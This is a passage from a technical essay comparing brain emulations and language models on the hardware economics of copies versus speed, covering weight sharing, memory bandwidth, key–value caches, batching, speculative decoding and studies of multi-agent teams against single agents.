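| Network on 18,432 nodes | Copies | Speed of each | Total thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Whole brain | 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Half brain | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Half brain | 2 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Half brain | 1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

For the whole brain, an operator who runs one fast mind instead of multiple slower copies loses only 6% of the total thinking. For the half brain, eight times the nodes give only 5.7 times the speed, so running copies is clearly the better use of the hardware if total thinking is what matters. Most of the loss comes from going from two half-brain copies to one, which increases speed by a factor of 1.5 but cuts total thinking by nearly a quarter. The machine may hold more than eight half-brain copies, because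 2,304 nodes is just the smallest half-brain run that Feng and colleagues report, and the network might fit on fewer.

CerebroSim's weights never change, so its copies could also share them, and then many more than four would fit. The extra copies wouldn't produce more thinking in total, because the nodes already spend most of the run calculating and each added copy would slow the others down.

### What sharing saves

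Sharing matters more on hardware whose speed is limited by memory access. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell proposes running 100 to 1,000 brain-like agents on 1,000 graphics processors. Cannell estimates that a brain's weights would take about 10 terabytes if each synapse could be compressed to roughly a bit, and that each agent would need another 10 to 100 gigabytes for its own activity. Cannell guesses that a brain is equivalent to about 10¹⁶ operations per second on such chips, which perform about 10¹⁵ each.

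Here is the count for 1,000 H100s, with 100 gigabytes of private memory per agent and 100 steps per second. It assumes the chips read all the weights and all the private data at every step.

| | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copies by arithmetic | 100 | 100 |
| Copies by memory | 700 | 7 |
| Copies by bandwidth | 235 | 3 |
| Copies the machine can run | 100 | 3 |

When agents share weights, arithmetic capacity limits how many the machine can run, and the result is at the bottom of Cannell's range. The same machine can run only three agents with separate weights, which leaves 97% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

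The result is sensitive to the size of each copy's private memory, because the total grows with every copy. In a comment about language models, Cannell pointed out that if each instance needs a terabyte of private memory, 1,000 instances need at least 1,000 terabytes. At a terabyte per copy, the count in the table's first column would fall from 100 to 23, because bandwidth would run out before arithmetic capacity. The compression to one bit per synapse matters even more, because at the inventory's eight bytes, 1,000 of these chips couldn't hold a single brain.

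### When the copies learn

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes how a new copy starts with the same memories and habits as the original and then has different experiences. If the weights are fixed, the copies come to differ only in their activity, but if the weights can change, memory the copies shared gradually becomes private to each one.

The safe approach is to give every copy a full set of synapses from the start. LineShine's 13,000 terabytes would hold 16 middle-case brains at eight bytes per synapse, but only one at the K computer's 96 bytes, which left room for plasticity.

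The alternative is to store the original once and keep a list of differences for each copy. If learning changes a synapse's four-byte state but not its wiring, each entry in the list takes about eight bytes, four to identify the synapse within its process and four for the new value. Once more than half of the synapses have changed, a complete new set of states takes less space than the list.

| Synapses changed in each copy | Private memory per copy (TB) | Copies that fit in LineShine's memory |
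|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 1,300 |
| 10% | 81 | 150 |
| All, with the same wiring | 401 | 30 |
| All, with new wiring | 801 | 16 |

In the top rows, the limit is memory bandwidth rather than capacity. LineShine's fast memory delivers about 180,000 terabytes per second, enough to run roughly 90 middle-case minds at normal speed if the program loads each neuron's data once every ten steps. Capacity becomes the limit once about a sixth of the synapses have changed. At a tenth of normal speed, the bandwidth would be enough for 900 minds, and capacity would become the limit before 2% of the synapses had changed.

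The list has to track changes to individual synapses. Operating systems let programs share memory until one changes it, but they usually copy a whole page of 4,096 bytes at the first change. A page holds 512 synapses. If 1% of synapses change at random, more than 99% of pages contain at least one changed synapse, so almost no memory stays shared.

The list's growth rate is harder to estimate. At the middle case's one spike per second, a learning rule that adjusts the weight slightly at every spike could change most of the brain's synapses within minutes. To keep the list short, the program would have to ignore small changes, and nobody knows which ones it could discard without erasing what the mind has learned.

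Operators could also limit the differences by ending copies early. Hanson expects that in an economy of emulations, most work would go to copies that start when the working day begins and end or retire by its close, many after about an hour of their own time. He estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from the task. Ending copies early would also free the memory that holds their changes.

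Once the copies' weights differ throughout the brain, batching saves little because the processor has to fetch each copy's weights separately, as in the second column of the H100 table. A spiking emulation loses less, because its sparse activity had already removed most of the benefit of batching.

### Merging copies again

If copies could merge their learning from time to time, they would go back to sharing one set of weights. No emulations exist to merge, but engineers merge artificial networks, usually by averaging their weights. Averaging often works when the networks start from the same trained weights and then train separately for a short time. It usually fails when they start from different random weights, because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in different roles.

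Copies of one mind start from identical weights, which makes them easier to merge, but averaging their weights still weakens what only one copy has learned. Suppose a synapse has a weight of 5, one copy raises it to 7 and another leaves it alone. The average is 6, and if only one of 300 copies had made the change, the average would be barely above 5. Adding the changes to the original weight would preserve the 7, but if both copies had learned the same thing and raised the weight to 7, the merged weight would be 9, which neither of them had. In an artificial network, engineers can try several merging methods and keep the one that scores best on a test, but it is much less clear how they would test whether a merged person still had both sets of memories. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks,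 and merging seems to require more than that.

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* discusses merging the simulated worlds that agents live in, and its closest equivalent for minds is a kind of dreaming. Brains record experiences while awake and retrain on them during sleep, and Cannell suggests that an agent could retrain on the experiences of many clones. A hundred clones in separate worlds might then learn almost 100 times faster than one. Training a single set of weights this way avoids having to combine different sets. But every clone would then remember all hundred lives, and Cannell warns that making agents share too much produces an undesirable "hivemind".

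Under the plan for 300 clones with a single working memory, the clones' thoughts would be merged on a much shorter timescale. Byrnes doubted that this would achieve much more than one thought at a time, and he seems right about any chain of reasoning in which each thought needs the result of the last. If the clones were all looking for the same thing, the merge could keep the best of the 300 thoughts, but it would have to discard most of what the others had found. Cannell did not explain in his reply how the merge would work.

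### Sending and pausing a copy

A LineShine node has 576 gigabytes of memory and can send about 200 gigabytes per second, so it can transmit its full contents in about three seconds. If 4,608 nodes each sent their contents to a partner at full speed, they could copy a whole brain in the same time. Sending the inventory's 800 terabytes to another city over a single link of 400 gigabits per second would take four and a half hours. A mind that kept running at 100 times normal speed during the transfer would experience that as more than two weeks. If the other machine already held the original and only 1% of the synapses had changed, the transfer would take about three minutes.

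A paused copy needs storage but no processors. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that a brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes. The upper figure is about one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. Its *Cost of human-level information storage* estimates that the disks would cost $300 to $3,000 at $30 per terabyte, or 0.7 to 7 cents an hour if they last five years. At the same price and lifespan, the 800 terabytes of the middle case would have cost $24,000, or about 55 cents an hour.

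*The Age of Em* predicts that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. At AI Impacts' prices, twelve full copies an hour would have needed $3,600 to $36,000 worth of disks. AI Impacts put the cost of running a brain in 2015 at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, so archiving would not have been the main expense. At 800 terabytes per copy, archiving would have cost $288,000 an hour, and the operator would have wanted to save only the changes.

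### How slowly a mind can run

Between a paused mind and one at normal speed there is a wide range of slow ones. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains Hanson's reasoning about the slowest speed that makes sense. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but the same amount of memory. The cost of a mind is therefore

cost per hour = storage + speed × computing at normal speed

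When computing is most of the cost, halving the speed nearly halves the total. Hanson defines the base speed as the speed at which storage and computing cost the same. It equals the hourly cost of storage divided by the hourly cost of computing at human speed. Slowing from the base speed to half of it saves only a quarter of the total, and the savings from slowing further soon become negligible.

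In *The Ghosts Of Em*, a blog post about emulations that retire to very slow speeds, Hanson puts the base speed between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. Grace estimates that a mind running at the middle estimate since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the cost of computing. AI Impacts based its estimate of $4,700 to $170,000 an hour on communication between neurons. At those prices, the base speed would be between 1/20,000,000 and 1/70,000 of human speed. Estimates based on arithmetic ranged from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour. At $3, the base speed would be between 1/430 and 1/43 of human speed, far above Hanson's whole range. The inventory's middle case supports the low end of these estimates, since 64 gaming cards could do its arithmetic.

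Hanson also relies on storage and computing getting cheaper at similar rates, and says the ratio of their prices had changed little in four decades. But AI Impacts noted in 2015 that storage prices had hardly fallen since 2011, after long falling tenfold about every 4.6 years. If computing gets cheaper and storage doesn't, the base speed rises.

A bigger problem is that these figures use the price of disks, while a running mind has to be in fast memory. Holding the middle-case brain in fast memory took about 500 times as many graphics cards as doing its arithmetic. If a mind stayed in fast memory, running it at a thousandth of normal speed would cost almost as much as running it at normal speed. That would contradict Hanson's estimate that cost is proportional to speed down to at least a millionth of human speed.

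The operator could still save money by running the mind in bursts and keeping it on disk in between. A 20-terabyte hard disk that reads 200 megabytes per second takes 28 hours to read in full, so 40 such disks working in parallel would load the 800 terabytes in 28 hours. With day-long bursts, the machine would spend more time loading the mind than running it, so the bursts should last weeks or months. A mind that averaged a thousandth of normal speed might run for a month and then wait 82 years to run again.

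## Language models as a working case

Companies already pause, copy and speed up large language models, though nobody has an emulated person to do this with. Thousands of conversations with the same model run at once on shared weights, and each conversation, a copy in the terms used here, has its own state.

### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, or word fragment. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and in each layer the calculation for a token also draws on the tokens before it, through a process called attention. For the fifth token, layer 2 uses what layer 1 calculated for tokens 1 to 5, but nothing that layer 2 calculates for the other tokens. If the text already exists, the chips can therefore process all its tokens together in layer 1, then all of them together in layer 2, and so on. A model with 40 layers processes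 a text of 1,000 tokens in 40 successive stages. Training works the same way because the training texts are already complete.

When writing, a language model can't start on the next token until the previous one has passed through the last layer, so a 40-layer model needs 40,000 successive stages to write 1,000 tokens. More chips can shorten each stage but can't reduce the number of stages, just as they can't reduce the number of time steps in a second of simulated brain activity.

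How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, calculates that one of Google's TPU v5e chips can run at full arithmetic speed when reading any text longer than 240 tokens, but needs 240 separate conversations at once to reach that speed when writing. Prices reflect this difference. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, recalls providers charging three to five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads.

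For each token, every layer calculates a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which contains the information passed on to them. The program stores both in a key–value cache to avoid recalculating them. Each conversation has its own cache, which grows with every token.

### The time for one token

To write a token, the chips read weights, read the cache and exchange results with one another. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from Epoch AI, combines these in a formula that amounts to

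time per token = exchanges + the larger of (reading time, arithmetic time)

The chips can read and calculate at the same time, but the formula assumes that they do neither during an exchange.

A current example is the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It has 552 billion weights, not counting a large look-up table that can stay in slower memory. It is a "mixture of experts", meaning that most of its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model uses 16 billion weights to write a token but only 8 billion to read one, because most of the text it reads can skip the upper half of the network.

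Suppose the model runs on eight Nvidia Rubin chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 20 terabytes per second. The weights take up 276 gigabytes at half a byte each, the precision that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports for the experts of the previous version. The main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 89 megabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

With a single conversation, the chips take about 0.05 milliseconds to read the 16 billion weights and less than a thousandth of a millisecond to read the cache. The exchanges between chips take far longer. Erdil assumes four per layer, or 160 for this model. On Nvidia's older H100s, an exchange among eight chips takes about 9 microseconds and starting the next calculation takes another 4, which adds up to 2.1 milliseconds over all 160 exchanges. If Rubin chips are no faster at this, exchanges and start-up take 98%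 of the time.

The table adds more conversations of the same length. It assumes that the chips read the whole cache for every token.

| Conversations | Weights read (GB) | Caches read (GB) | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.09 | 2.1 | 470 | 470 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 261 | 9 | 3.8 | 270 | 27,000 |
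| 1,000 | 276 | 89 | 4.4 | 230 | 230,000 |
| 10,000 | 276 | 890 | 9.4 | 110 | 1.1 million |

Adding conversations at first increases the amount of weight data read, because different conversations use different experts. With 100 conversations, nearly every expert is used by at least one token at each step. Beyond that, additional conversations mostly share the same weight reads. With 10,000 conversations, each runs at less than a quarter of the speed of a single conversation running alone, but together they produce about 2,300 times as much text. In practice the bottom rows would be slower, because chips also exchange larger messages when batches are larger.

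### How many conversations keep the chips busy

According to Pope, most graphics processors can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one weight, and this ratio has stayed fairly stable over several generations. If the caches are small, arithmetic therefore becomes the limit at

batch size = 300 × (all weights ÷ weights used per token)

For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the batch is 300 × 552 ÷ 16, or about 10,000 conversations. It depends only on the share of the weights that each token uses, not on the size of the model or the number of chips. Pope estimated 2,000 to 3,000 for a DeepSeek model, assuming that each token uses an eighth of the experts. But Pope also says that model has 37 billion active weights out of 700 billion, which would put the batch at about 5,700.

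A request doesn't have to wait long to join a large batch. Pope explains that providers start a new step about every 20 milliseconds, whether or not the batch is full, and a new request joins the next step. That is roughly how long a chip needs to read its entire memory once, and a longer step would only give it time to read the same data again.

### How long conversations shrink the batch

The weights leave about 2,000 gigabytes free on the eight chips. The number of conversations that fit depends on the design of the cache, which has changed a great deal. The table compares three models, each with 2,000 gigabytes for its caches.

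| Model | Cache per token | Conversation of 100,000 tokens | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 360 kilobytes | 36 GB | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 kilobytes | 6 GB | 330 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.089 GB | 22,000 |

Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion weights, which take up 244 gigabytes. With more than seven conversations of this length, the chips spend longer reading caches than weights. Batching doesn't reduce the cache reading per token, because every conversation has its own cache. Erdil calculates that at a rent of $2 an hour for an H100, reading the cache alone would cost $6.06 per million tokens written. A cache the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's would cut that to about 1.5 cents.

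DeepSeek reached 890 bytes by storing numbers at lower precision, merging neighbouring entries and letting several layers share one cache. For each token, the model scans an index and fetches the 512 entries that seem most relevant rather than reading the whole cache, so the reading times in the earlier table are upper limits. But the memory can hold only about 2,300 conversations of a million tokens, the longest the model supports, which is less than a quarter of the number needed to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

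These improvements weaken a prediction that Pope made on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026. Pope said that memory bandwidth had kept the maximum length of conversations around 100,000 to 200,000 tokens for a year or two, and he saw no very good way around it. That same month, DeepSeek released V4, which handles a million tokens with a tenth of its predecessor's cache. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had suggested that an AI would need a record of 100 million tokens to match an employee who has been on the job for a month. At 890 bytes per token, such a record would take up 89 gigabytes, so the eight chips could hold 22 of them. This calculation doesn't show whether a model could make good use of so long a record.

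### Economies of scale

In *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* (2023), Erdil argued that because of the memory bottleneck, a person running a large model alone might pay a thousand times as much as a company serving many people together. The company would need about 1,000 simultaneous users to make good use of its chips. If each person used the service for ten minutes a day, it would need at least 144,000 users in total, and perhaps close to a million to keep the service steady around the clock. Erdil contrasted this with the brain, which runs well at a batch size of one.

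Sparse models have since raised the threshold. By the same calculation, filling a batch of 10,000 takes about 1.4 million users. That is far more than a hobbyist or small firm has, but still modest for a large company. Pope estimates that a single efficient system needs only about a thousandth of the traffic of Google's Gemini.

Measured savings are smaller than the theory allows, at least over the range researchers have tested. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which the cost per token fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose sixfold, from 8 to 48. The paper adds that the steepest savings come at even lighter loads, which the experiment did not test.

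### Clock speed and speed of thought

Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* disputes the common conclusion that AI thinks millions of times faster than humans. That conclusion comes from comparing a processor's clock, which ticks about a billion times per second, with a neuron, which fires at most a few hundred times. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100. A language model needs perhaps 200 of these longer multiplications in a row for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds. It therefore produces 50 tokens per second, which Erdil equated to 20 words. A person can type about one word per second, so the gap is a factor of 20.

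One commenter replied that the limit comes from sharing circuits. With a separate multiplier for every weight, a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, could run around a million times faster than a brain, but it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil answered that on a much larger machine of this kind, signals would take too long to cross the silicon. The commenter proposed dividing the layers among many chips, each passing its results to the next. This arrangement produces more tokens per second in total, but each token still has to pass through all the chips before the next one in the same conversation can start.

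The figure of 50 tokens per second is out of date. NVIDIA reports over 150 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on its GB200 NVL72 system, which connects 72 chips. Erdil's estimate of 20 milliseconds per token is based on multiplications large enough to use each chip efficiently, but an operator can accept less efficient ones for more speed. The argument still holds, because even at 150 tokens per second, a one-gigahertz clock ticks nearly seven million times per token.

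Erdil suggested comparing total arithmetic instead. If all AI systems together did more operations per second than all human brains, AI cognition would be faster "in some important sense". But that measures the total work of all copies, not the speed of any one copy.

### How far more chips can speed up one instance

Erdil's 2025 paper calculates how fast a single instance can get if money is no object. In a simplified version, an exchange among *n* chips takes 2 microseconds × (√*n* − 1), so the time per token is

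layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√*n* − 1) + reading time on one chip ÷ *n*

GPT-3 has 96 layers, and one H100 would take 106 milliseconds to read its weights at two bytes each.

| H100 chips | Reading (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 68 |
| 42 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 148 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 125 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 14.6 | 67 |

Speed peaks at 42 chips, which are slightly more than twice as fast as 8 but take about five times the hardware. 400 chips are no faster than 8. The last rows somewhat underestimate the speed, because engineers would use a better pattern of exchanges on a large system. Still, the curve has the same shape as the one for spiking networks.

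This model implies, as a rule of thumb, that a language model's speed falls with the square root of its number of weights, so one four times as large runs half as fast. Google's PaLM models fit the rule well. The version with 8 billion weights took 4 milliseconds per token, so the rule predicts 11 milliseconds for the version with 62 billion and 33 for the version with 540 billion. The actual times were 13 and 32 milliseconds.

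Doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20%, because exchanges among GPUs take as long as before. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the paper, an exchange among eight H100s using one common protocol takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. If latency were zero, operators could quadruple the speed each time they doubled the cost per token, without limit.

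How engineers divide the model among chips also matters. Putting different layers on different chips makes room for a larger model but doesn't process a single token any faster, because the token still passes through the chips one after another. To speed up a single conversation, engineers have to make the chips work on the same layer together. In mixture-of-experts models, engineers put different experts on different chips, so any chip may need to send data to any other. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can reach every other through one switch. Connections between racks have about an eighth of the bandwidth of those within a rack, so engineers try to keep each layer on a single rack.

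### What a faster instance costs

The simplest way to speed up a conversation is to run it in a smaller batch. Patel mentioned on the podcast that several coding services offer a fast mode that runs at 2.5 times the speed for 6 times the price. Pope thinks the main difference is batch size. The earlier table shows a similar tradeoff, where cutting the batch from 10,000 conversations to 1,000 makes each one about 2.1 times faster and each token nearly five times as expensive.

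Speculative decoding gets around part of the sequence. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. It can do so because the draft already exists, so checking is a form of reading. The program accepts or rejects each drafted token by a rule that leaves the probabilities of the final text exactly as if the large model had written it alone. At the first rejection, the program replaces that token, discards the rest of the draft and starts again. If each token has a chance *a* of acceptance and the draft is *k* tokens long, one check yields on average

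(1 − *a*ᵏ) ÷ (1 − *a*) tokens

If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being accepted and a pass can produce at most five tokens, the average is 3.4 tokens per pass. The actual gain is smaller because drafting takes time. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding raised the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost per token by 12%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash drafts five tokens at once with a method introduced in *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The method estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted and checks fewer tokens when the system is busy, because every rejected token uses arithmetic that another conversation could have used.

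Mistakes are easier to correct here than in OACM, the optimistic brain simulator. A rejected token has affected nothing outside its own conversation, so the program can delete it.

Designers can also make each token use fewer weights, but the model must then be larger. Pope cites an older experiment in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active weights did as well as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion weights. It needed about three-quarters less arithmetic but far more memory. This design saves the most time reading weights when batches are small, because a large batch uses nearly every expert. Storing each weight in half as many bits shortens the time per token by roughly 20% but may lower quality.

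The most expensive option is to keep all the weights in on-chip memory. Groq's chips read up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as fast as an H100. But when Erdil compared providers using 2024 data, Groq was only two to three times faster than the best service on Nvidia hardware, about what the model predicts. Each Groq chip holds around 230 megabytes, so DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need 1,200 of them for its weights alone.

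### Where the comparison with brains holds and where it fails

Conversations with a language model share its weights but keep private records, as copies of a brain emulation could. If two conversations begin with the same text, the program can store that part of the cache once, much as two copies of a person would share everything up to the moment of copying. In both cases, communication limits how fast a single instance can run. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 160 exchanges per token, and an emulated brain with a shortest delay of 0.1 milliseconds needs 10,000 exchanges per second of simulated time.

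A language model is inactive between requests. An emulated brain would have to keep updating its neurons at every step, even with nothing to see or do, or it would stop experiencing time. A provider can pause a conversation for days using almost no resources. It can move the conversation's cache to disk, or delete the cache and rebuild it later by having the model reread the text, processing all the tokens in parallel. Nobody could rebuild the state of a person's brain from a transcript of what the person had said.

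The larger difference is that a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and whatever it learns during a conversation is kept in the cache. If each conversation changed the weights separately, as each copy of a brain would when it learned, each would eventually need its own 276 gigabytes of weights. The eight chips could then hold eight copies instead of thousands.

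## Deciding between more copies, more speed and a larger mind

Someone with enough hardware for eight copies of a mind could instead use it to run one copy faster, and the better choice depends on the work. Answering letters from a thousand people is a thousand separate tasks, so a thousand copies can take one each. In a long proof, each step may need the result of the step before, so a second copy would have to wait for the first to finish. A drug trial takes as long as the patients need to respond, so neither more copies nor faster ones would shorten it.

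### Replacing speed with copies

Most projects contain some of each kind of work. With *n* copies at normal speed, a project takes

time = waiting + dependent steps + divisible work ÷ *n* + coordination

One mind that runs *n* times faster needs

time = waiting + (dependent steps + divisible work) ÷ *n*

The copies can match the fast mind only if nearly all the thinking divides and coordination takes hardly any time.

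Suppose a project would take one mind 1,000 hours, with 100 spent waiting for experiments, 200 on steps that depend on one another and 700 on work that can be divided among copies. Suppose also that each copy must spend half an hour with every other copy to exchange results.

| *n* | Copies, no coordination (hours) | Copies with coordination (hours) | One mind, *n* times faster (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
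| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 370 | 375 | 190 |
| 37 | 319 | 337 | 124 |
| 100 | 307 | 357 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 301 | 800 | 101 |

The second column applies Amdahl's law to a team. Once coordination time is included, the team finishes soonest with 37 copies, and in a team of a thousand each copy spends 500 hours in meetings. In a hierarchy where every ten copies report to a leader, every ten leaders report to another, and so on, the reports pass through three levels and take only about 15 hours. The thousand copies then finish in about 316 hours, but the leaders at the top hear only summaries.

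Coordination also uses hardware. Ten copies spend a combined 45 hours in meetings, on top of 900 hours of thinking. If running one mind ten times faster adds less than 5% to the cost of each hour of its thinking, the fast mind is cheaper than the ten copies and finishes in half the time. With 37 copies, meetings take 666 hours, so the fast mind is cheaper if speed adds less than 74% to that hourly cost. Unrelated tasks need no meetings, so copies are cheaper for them whenever speed adds any cost.

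The fast mind can't finish before the 100 hours of waiting are over. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explores this limit with a room, borrowed from an anime series, in which a year passes for every day outside. Programmers could emerge after a day with a year's worth of improvements, but they would still have to test them on real users. They would also have aged a year and been unable to ask anyone outside a question. An emulation would escape most of these problems, since it doesn't age, can send messages at any time, and can turn to another task or slow down while it waits. If it simply waited at a thousand times normal speed, the 100 hours would feel like more than 11 years.

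### Teams of language models against single ones

Researchers can directly test how well copies replace speed by comparing a group of AI agents with a single agent on the same computing budget. AI agents are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. If four agents write 1,000 tokens each at the same time, a single agent would have to run four times faster to write 4,000 tokens in the same period. The comparison still works if researchers let the single agent run for longer instead, as they usually do.

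*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same limit on total reasoning steps. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63% and a single agent scored 35%. The single agent went through news and company filings one at a time and covered too little, while the team could search several sources at once.

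On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To build a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third did necessary work. On office and software tasks, teams mostly did between 15% worse and 6% better than a single agent.

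Kim and colleagues found that coordination added 58% to the work when agents only handed in their results at the end, and 515% in the structure with the most communication. Both are far above the 5% for ten copies in the example. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Today's models are well ahead of the strongest in the study (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), so teams would probably gain less on the same tasks now. The statistical model behind these patterns explains only 37% of the variation in the results.

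The losses occur partly because agents have to put what they know into messages. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that a message depends entirely on what the sender has read and thought, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the sender already had, and usually contains less. An agent with all the sender's information could write itself the same message and reach the same decision, so in principle it can do at least as well as the team.

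Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts, giving single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens. A single agent matched or beat five kinds of team, except at a budget of 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. The margins were often narrow. At 500 tokens, a single agent answered 39% of the questions correctly on average, and the best type of team 38%. The argument also depends on an agent making full use of all the text it is given. Language models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with single agents on such texts because teams can split and filter them.

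Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Total token use rose with team size, but tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose again. Wu and colleagues treat eight as the efficient size, but adding an idle agent would also lower the average. The rise beyond eight is more informative because it suggests that coordination takes up more of each agent's effort as the number of possible pairs grows, from 28 among eight agents to 496 among 32.

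The evidence from people is thinner. In *New report*, Yudkowsky mentions the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a large crowd that voted on its moves. In the discussion that followed, one participant guessed that teams of up to five people scale almost linearly and that much larger teams scale very badly. Another thought that a new member of a huge chess team would mostly consider moves that others had already examined. Kasparov was a far better player than most of the crowd, so the match is weak evidence about copies. A fairer test would match a thousand equally skilled players against one of them who had a thousand times as long to think.

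### One long chain of thought or many short ones

Researchers have run something close to this test by letting one model either think for a long time or make many short attempts and vote on the answer. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved that in some cases, one long chain of reasoning is worth exponentially many short ones for working out whether points in a network are connected. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar gap on tasks with many successive steps. Voting among short attempts by Google's Gemma 3 helped slightly but did not match sequential reasoning with the same number of tokens.

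*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) seems to contradict this. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several independent attempts were about 22% more accurate than one chain lengthened by prompting the model to keep thinking, and 47% more accurate than a chain of fixed length. *ParaThinker* (2025) suggests this is because the first few tokens can commit a model to a poor approach. The paper describes a single model trained to follow several independent lines of thought before it answers.

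These results are a good reason to try several approaches, but a weak argument for choosing copies over speed. A mind running ten times faster could make the same ten attempts one after another, starting afresh each time, and finish as soon as ten copies working in parallel. The copies couldn't match the faster mind on the network problems, where short attempts cannot replace the long chain.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

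The largest known team of agents solved a much harder problem. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at the same time proved in 88 hours that it can, with speeds that grow without limit under a smooth outside force. The whole Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages.

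The work divided well because nobody knew which approach would succeed. OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. It later passed the most useful insights from each group to others, including the group that found the proof. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they mostly worked alone.

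Some stages still had to wait for others. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations, and OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Once the proof was complete, writing and checking a computer-verifiable version took another 17 hours.

Writing that much in 88 hours required multiple copies, because no single agent could have done it. At 150 tokens per second, the speed NVIDIA reports for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one agent would take 27 years to write 130 billion tokens. To finish in 88 hours, it would have to write about 410,000 tokens per second, hundreds of times faster than any language model discussed so far.

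But a single agent might have needed far fewer tokens. OpenAI reports no run with one agent, or with a thousand, so nobody can tell whether the 10,000 agents were 10,000 times faster than one or only ten times, or how much work they duplicated. A single agent would have had to summarise its earlier work, because a record of 130 billion tokens would fill 116 terabytes even with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's compact cache. Its summaries would have lost detail, much as a team's messages do.

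The speed is also hard to interpret because OpenAI switched to a better version of its model during the run, and started the run after hearing a rumour that others had solved two famous problems. The rumour may have helped it decide where to look. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes the dispute that followed with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release.

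A useful experiment would give the same problem to teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of the same model and record how long each team took. An easier problem than Navier–Stokes would make this cheaper. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts Navier–Stokes alone at about $6.5 million.

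### Karnofsky's case for copying

Karnofsky argues that the ability to copy people would transform the economy even if nobody thought any faster. In the growth models behind the argument, people have ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output once allowed people to raise more children, who had more ideas, so growth accelerated. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Instant copying would restore it, because output could again pay for more people, and the copies would be adults from the start.

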